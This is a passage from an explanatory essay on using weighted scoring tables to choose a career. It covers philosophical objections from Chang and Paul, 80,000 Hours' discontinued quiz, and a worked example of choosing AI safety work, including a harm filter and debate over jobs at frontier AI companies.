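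Score ranges allow for parity better than single figures do. For risky options, 80,000 Hours suggests using a realistic best and worst case for each factor, or a 90% confidence interval. If law scores between 3.2 and 4.1 and philosophy between 3.0 and 4.3, the ranges still overlap after a raise worth 0.1. Parity applies only to options of roughly similar value, so people can still use rough scores to narrow 30 ideas to five.

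Chang's advice for the last step differs from 80,000 Hours'. She says a person can commit to a career by putting their will behind something it offers, such as intellectual excitement, which creates a reason that did not exist before. They can also drift into whichever option is easiest. She considers this rational too, though she remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters". 80,000 Hours treats unease at this stage as a possible sign that the person has overlooked something. If Chang is right, there may be nothing left to find, and more investigation will only delay the choice.

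### Experiences that nobody can rate in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul is concerned with choices where people cannot try the options first, as they can with desserts. Her main case in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is the decision to have a child, but she says her argument extends to many other life choices.

The standard account of rational choice requires a person to estimate the value and probability of each outcome. When people decide whether to become parents, much of the value lies in what being a parent would be like for them. But some experiences teach a person something they could not have learned any other way. Paul compares the future parent to Mary, a scientist in a famous thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, Mary cannot know what seeing red is like, or whether it will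 delight or frighten her. Paul argues that the future parent likewise cannot estimate the value of the outcome, so any number they assign to it is rationally unacceptable, even if it happens to be correct.

Rules for deciding under ignorance do not solve this problem. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but a person still has to know how bad each outcome would be to apply it. Paul also thinks other people's reports are not enough, just as nobody can learn how Vegemite tastes from descriptions of it.

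The argument casts doubt on a career table's ratings for engaging work and other conditions that depend on how a job feels. It may also cast doubt on the weights. *Transformative Choice* (Paul, 2015) explains that transformative experiences often change people's preferences. A student who gives salary a weight of 10% may give it 30% after a decade in finance, and it is unclear which weight the student should use to decide.

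Many of Paul's published critics argue that she demands too much knowledge. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a new experience usually resembles familiar ones in some ways, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. Chang's *Transformative Choices* also denies that such cases pose a special problem for standard theories of rational choice. Some empirical evidence supports this side. Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones, though they may predict both poorly.

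In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen objects instead that people overestimate how much their choices will affect their happiness, and that goods such as achievement matter more than how a life feels. The argument suits 80,000 Hours' readers, who care about impact as well as their own experience. Villiger defends Paul on this point, arguing that an unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything a person knows.

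Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery, by asking whether one wants to find out what the new life is like. Exploration value differs from this because 80,000 Hours wants people to explore so that they can make better choices later. According to Villiger, critics replied that the value of discovery does not help someone choose between two transformative options, a situation many job-seekers face.

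Paul's argument is weaker for careers than for parenthood, because people can often try a career first through a small project or an internship. This ladder of tests gives them some of the experience that Paul says is missing. It is best at showing what the daily work is like and worst at showing how ten years in the job will change their values.

### The career quiz

80,000 Hours once offered a much quicker way to rank careers, a "career recommender" quiz launched in August 2015 that took about three minutes (80,000 Hours, 2015). It told readers that the quiz might significantly change the course of their careers. Smerdon (2015) reported in *What Career Will Give You the Greatest Social Impact?* that the quiz asked six questions and returned the four best-matched careers. Smerdon's own result was marketing. At the launch, 80,000 Hours still planned to check that the quiz gave good answers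 for every possible set of inputs.

In 2018 a reader complained on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours' career quiz told them to become a policy-focused civil servant in the British government whatever they entered, without asking whether they were British. 80,000 Hours replied that this happened only when users said no to the most competitive fields, but agreed that the quiz had major problems. Staff had last reviewed it in 2016, and it no longer matched the organisation's views. They had removed most links to it and added a warning, and were considering deleting it. They had meant it as a fun way to think of new options and had expected the six-question format to make this obvious, but they admitted that they had failed to anticipate how people would use it.

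The quiz shows how readily people treat a ranked answer as advice, although its makers supplied the ratings, whereas a person filling in a table supplies their own. 80,000 Hours has also stopped publishing numerical weightings for its list of global problems. Arden Koehler explained that the organisation's views were not based on the estimates behind the numbers, and that the estimates suggested misleading precision. When a commenter proposed a new weighted factor model using the factors that did shape those views, she was unsure whether to try it and guessed that it would mislead people in the same way.

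The rankings that remain can mislead too. On an 80,000 Hours podcast, an adviser described people who see technical AI safety research at the top of the organisation's list of careers and conclude that they have to do it, even if they would hate the work. The list does not account for individual fit. The adviser also warned against constantly reconsidering one's career. The interviewer recognised this habit in herself, having worked for six or seven years without staying in any job for more than 12 months, partly because each new opening seemed more impactful than her current work. The adviser recommended comparing options seriously, choosing one for a fixed period and ignoring alternatives by default until that period ends.

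Scoring can encourage people to put off a decision, because they can always refine the numbers further. 80,000 Hours reminds readers that there is no perfect decision and that failing to decide is a bigger mistake than choosing imperfectly. Close scores are often a reason to stop scoring. If two jobs are nearly equal in value, choosing the worse one does little harm. If they only look equal because the person knows too little about them, talking to someone in the field will help more than changing the weights.

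### Scores as a way of probing one's thinking

80,000 Hours generally replies to such objections that people should use ratings to probe their own thinking and should not simply follow the total. A commenter on *Prioritisation* reports benefiting in this way. While building a model of possible careers, they noticed that some of their scores rested more on "vibes" than on knowledge, so they set out to learn as much about those careers as about the others.

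Mistakes in the arithmetic matter less when people use scores in this way. Someone who is dismayed to see the office job win by 8.2 to 3.15 has learned that the scale or the weights do not reflect what they care about. Chang's argument also loses most of its force, because the person can treat two careers as on a par whatever their totals. The reply is weaker against Paul's argument, because a table can show someone which ratings are guesses but cannot supply the missing experience.

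The reply also depends on people using scores as 80,000 Hours intends, and users of the quiz did not. And a job-seeker who overrules the total whenever it feels wrong is back to weighing the factors by judgement. In the hiring research, formulas did better than experts' own judgement, so that job-seeker loses the benefit of following one.

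## Using the process to choose AI safety work

AI safety jobs are hard to compare in this way because informed people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive and even about whether some of the jobs do more good than harm. The work also varies widely. Technical researchers look for ways to stop AI systems behaving dangerously, policy staff work on laws and international agreements, and security specialists protect AI models from theft. Others run the organisations or explain the risks to the public. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* also listed grantmaking, advocacy, AI hardware and "fieldbuilding" (bringing more people into the field).

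On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, Todd said that many organisations name operations, such as management, hiring and accounting, as their biggest shortage. Communications staff are also in short supply, and policy and government still need many people. He would welcome more technical researchers too. However, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes fierce competition for places despite a strong need for researchers, and attributes this to a lack of managers. A team with nobody free to supervise newcomers will turn good applicants away. Someone who has run a department elsewhere may therefore have better prospects than a talented graduate who can program.

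### What the factors and tests mean in this field

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, offer some of the best career capital. Their staff use the newest systems and meet many of the people who will shape them. But 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in one. Supportive conditions, such as pay and location, also vary. Companies and many nonprofits pay technical staff well, while universities and governments pay less. Much of the technical work is in the San Francisco Bay Area or London.

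Immediate impact is the hardest factor to rate because people disagree about which work helps, and a single rating of 4 doesn't show that disagreement. 80,000 Hours expects that whatever a technical researcher works on, some people in the field will think it is useless. Critics of some strategies believe those strategies increase the danger.

Personal fit is easier to judge, because some employers have described what they look for. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview research engineer candidates who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major software library or fix a very serious bug in one. AI models can now do much of this programming, so someone who passes such a test with their help has shown less skill than these employers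 were looking for.

A few hundred hours is also more than the ladder of tests allows for a project. For the quicker tests, Todd recommends a reading list, an introductory course such as one from the training organisation BlueDot, and then conversations with people at organisations that might hire. A good question to ask them is what to do over the next three months to have the best chance of getting a particular job. A small project, such as a piece of software or a few blog posts, tests fit and gives employers something to look at. Fellowships are the final step and last from three months to two years.

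### A software engineer with three options

In this invented example, a software engineer is choosing between a research fellowship, a government post in AI policy and their current job. The fellowship is badly paid but would teach the engineer the most. The policy post looks more useful, though the engineer has never done such work. The current job is comfortable and does little for the world.

| | Career capital | Immediate impact | Personal fit | Supportive conditions | Exploration value | Score, early-career weights | Score, short-timeline weights |
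|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Early-career weights* | 30% | 15% | 25% | 10% | 20% | | |
| *Short-timeline weights* | 10% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 15% | | |
| Fellowship | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.60 | 3.30 |
| Policy post | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Current job | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.60 |

The early-career weights suit someone with decades to use what they learn. The short-timeline weights suit someone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a few years. Under these weights, the policy post leads by only 0.05.

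Suppose the engineer then spends three weeks on a small research project, enjoys it and does well, and raises the fellowship's fit score from 3 to 4. With short-timeline weights, the fellowship now scores 3.55 and leads again. The extra point of fit adds 0.25 to the total, five times the gap that changing the weights produced.

If the engineer moves all the weights from the early-career set towards the short-timeline set, the fellowship stays ahead for 86% of the way, until impact has a weight of about 36%. A dispute over whether impact deserves 20% or 30% would therefore not change the top choice. The current job comes last throughout, even if the engineer multiplies impact by fit instead of adding them.

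The weights affect whether a test is worth doing. With early-career weights, the fellowship stays ranked first even if the fit of either new option changes by a point, so the engineer might as well apply. With short-timeline weights, the same change can reverse the order. Suppose the project is equally likely to raise or lower the fellowship's fit by a point. The engineer would then choose the fellowship if its fit rose and the policy post if it fell, for an average score of 3.45, compared with 3.35 for choosing the policy post now.

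The engineer should also question the 2 for fit in the policy post, which is a guess about work they have never done. A two-hour conversation with a civil servant takes much less time than a three-week project. If the engineer raised the rating to 3 after that conversation, the policy post would score 3.60 and rank first even if the project succeeded.

### Timelines and career stage

Todd described three scenarios on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the fastest, AI can do AI research itself within a couple of years, as staff at the frontier companies expect, and AI that can do almost any job on a computer follows around 2028 to 2030. In the middle scenario, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving and progress stalls, possibly for decades. Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimated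 a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

Career capital and exploration are more valuable when more time is available. Some people argue for planning for the fastest scenario anyway, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. Todd replies that many people can do little so soon. A student who has just started university might not graduate before 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A young person may therefore do better to plan for the middle scenario and accept the risk of being too late.

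He combines the two views by aiming for the year in which a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of help. More exactly, a person should keep building ability for as long as it grows proportionally faster than the value of help falls. Someone whose ability grows tenfold in ten years improves by 26% a year, and someone whose ability grows a hundredfold improves by 58%. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the value of help falls by less than about 21% a year for the first person or 37% for the second. Clark's estimate implies a chance of roughly 30% a year that AI research becomes automated. If that were the deadline for being useful, the first person should act now and the second should keep building ability. The rule ignores any good they do while learning, and few people know which of the two they resemble.

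For established people, short timelines and career stage both favour impact over career capital. For students the two conflict, and Todd suggests that younger people generally lean towards the middle scenario. It is easy to count timelines twice, as when an engineer lowers the fellowship's career capital rating because there may be no time to use the skills, and then lowers the weight of career capital for the same reason.

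### Three months or several years

80,000 Hours' advisers think that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. Todd says he has seen many people make dramatic changes within months, but that it is not easy and many of the jobs have a lot of applicants per place.

For technical research, 80,000 Hours gives a wider range of times. A strong software engineer could apply for some research jobs immediately. Exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes moved in less than a year, while others may need several years to build the skills. Most research leads have a PhD. The estimates are compatible if three months is the time needed to reach a first fellowship or an operations job, rather than to become a researcher who sets a team's direction. Advisers also hear a good deal from people who succeeded, and no one can tell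 from a list of successful moves how many others took the same steps without success.

Some people have also entered the field by slower routes. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue, but did not see how she could have a large impact that way. She explored policy and nonprofits, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and moved from there into AI ethics and policy. She eventually became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Kit Harris needed months of trials to choose his next job.

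The engineer's table leaves this out because it scores the jobs as if both employers will make an offer. Applying to both is a better use of time than arguing over a gap of 0.05. For people who get no offers, Todd suggests spending one or two years learning a useful skill elsewhere, or helping from their current job through donations, public writing or politics.

### The harm filter

A harmful job can also score highly. Suppose a frontier company offers the engineer a job making its models more capable. The engineer rates it 5 each for career capital, fit and supportive conditions, 4 for exploration value, and 1, the lowest rating, for impact. With early-career weights, the job scores 4.20, well above the fellowship. A scale from 1 to 5 has no negative numbers, so harmful work gets the same impact rating as useless work.

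A harm filter applies separately from the scores. If many informed people think an option would be damaging, the person removes or modifies it, whatever its total score. For AI companies, 80,000 Hours suggests, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work whose main effects include speeding up progress towards transformative AI. It thinks this covers the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies, including sales, marketing, HR and operations, and recommends avoiding them unless the person greatly trusts the company's leadership. Under this advice, an operations manager whom a safety nonprofit badly needs should usually turn down the same job at a frontier company.

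Safety research, information security and some governance roles can pass the filter, so the engineer could modify the option by asking to join a safety team. However, the change has to last, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for these roles to try out for others.

80,000 Hours disputes the common argument that taking a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. It replies that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person would probably do more harm than a replacement. It also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harm oneself, even if the harm would happen regardless.

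The filter is hard to apply because informed people disagree widely. Read literally, it would exclude even safety jobs at AI companies, and perhaps some nonprofit research that critics consider dangerous. 80,000 Hours, whose verdict on frontier companies is "it's complicated", uses the filter more as a reason to look closely at a job than as a strict rule.

### The dispute over AI companies

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he left to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited him unusually well to this work, and he expected to learn a great deal from seeing AI development up close. He was not sure that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought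 it was plausible enough to be worth finding out. In 80,000 Hours' terms, he relied on personal fit and exploration value as well as impact, but he gave no ratings or weights.

Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might be the cause. He wrote that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He still judged Anthropic good for the world on balance, mainly because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in testing for danger. But he didn't think his decision depended on this, since a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation.

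The EA Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes the opposite view, arguing that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher will not improve the odds much, even if they resist the pressures of the job. A binding agreement may also stop the researcher from taking important safety findings elsewhere.

Carlsmith agrees with much of the first point, since he thinks nobody has an adequate plan. He and the critic disagree about what one more person can achieve inside. Before joining Anthropic, he negotiated the freedom to write about AI in general without the company's approval, though not about his work there. He said that losing the ability to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A software engineer without a public reputation is less likely to get such terms. Until May 2024,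 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, which supports the critic's worry about agreements.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. 80,000 Hours itself discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. This is a reason to also ask someone without such ties, though it does not make 80,000 Hours' advice wrong.

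To reduce some of the risks, 80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company and avoid depending on the salary, so that they can leave if the work turns out to be harmful. Carlsmith planned to do both by staying in touch with people who hold different views and managing his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value.

### Two other choices

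*Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes a different move out of Open Philanthropy, to a foreign-policy think tank. The attraction was a network of people outside the usual AI safety circles who knew international affairs and took AI risks seriously. Carlsmith, by contrast, accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety-minded people at one company. The two jobs called for different skills, so neither choice shows that the other was wrong. But someone rating career capital might notice that contacts in a new community can be worth more than additional contacts in a familiar one.

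Around 2016, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that it was a good time to start working on AI, but Todd decided not to switch. He kept building the effective altruism movement because the work suited his skills and produced people who could move to whichever problem proved most pressing. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice, because many people who followed it now hold senior positions. His reasons were sensible given how uncertain AI timelines were then, and his regret partly reflects how things turned out.

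### Putting a number on the work

Some people try to calculate the effect of such a choice instead of rating it. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours considered whether someone worried about AI risk should spend time making AI more capable in order to learn skills for safety work. The expert argued that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the workforce, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. The expert thought the benefit to safety of a better-trained person, who might lead a new area of research, was probably much larger. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

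The expert quantified the harm but not the benefit. The two can be roughly compared using 80,000 Hours' estimate that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety in 2022. One more person would increase the safety field by 1/300, which is 20 times the proportional increase from adding that person to the conference's authors. A year of safety work would therefore offset a year of capabilities work if a 1% increase in capabilities work raised the risk of catastrophe 20 times as much as a 1% increase in safety work lowered it. Nobody has measured either effect, and both fields have grown since 2022.

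The result also depends heavily on who the expert counted. Many conference authors do work that has little to do with the most advanced models, whereas an engineer at a frontier company may work on them directly. If only 600 of the 6,000 authors were bringing transformative AI closer, the break-even figure would fall from 20 to 2.
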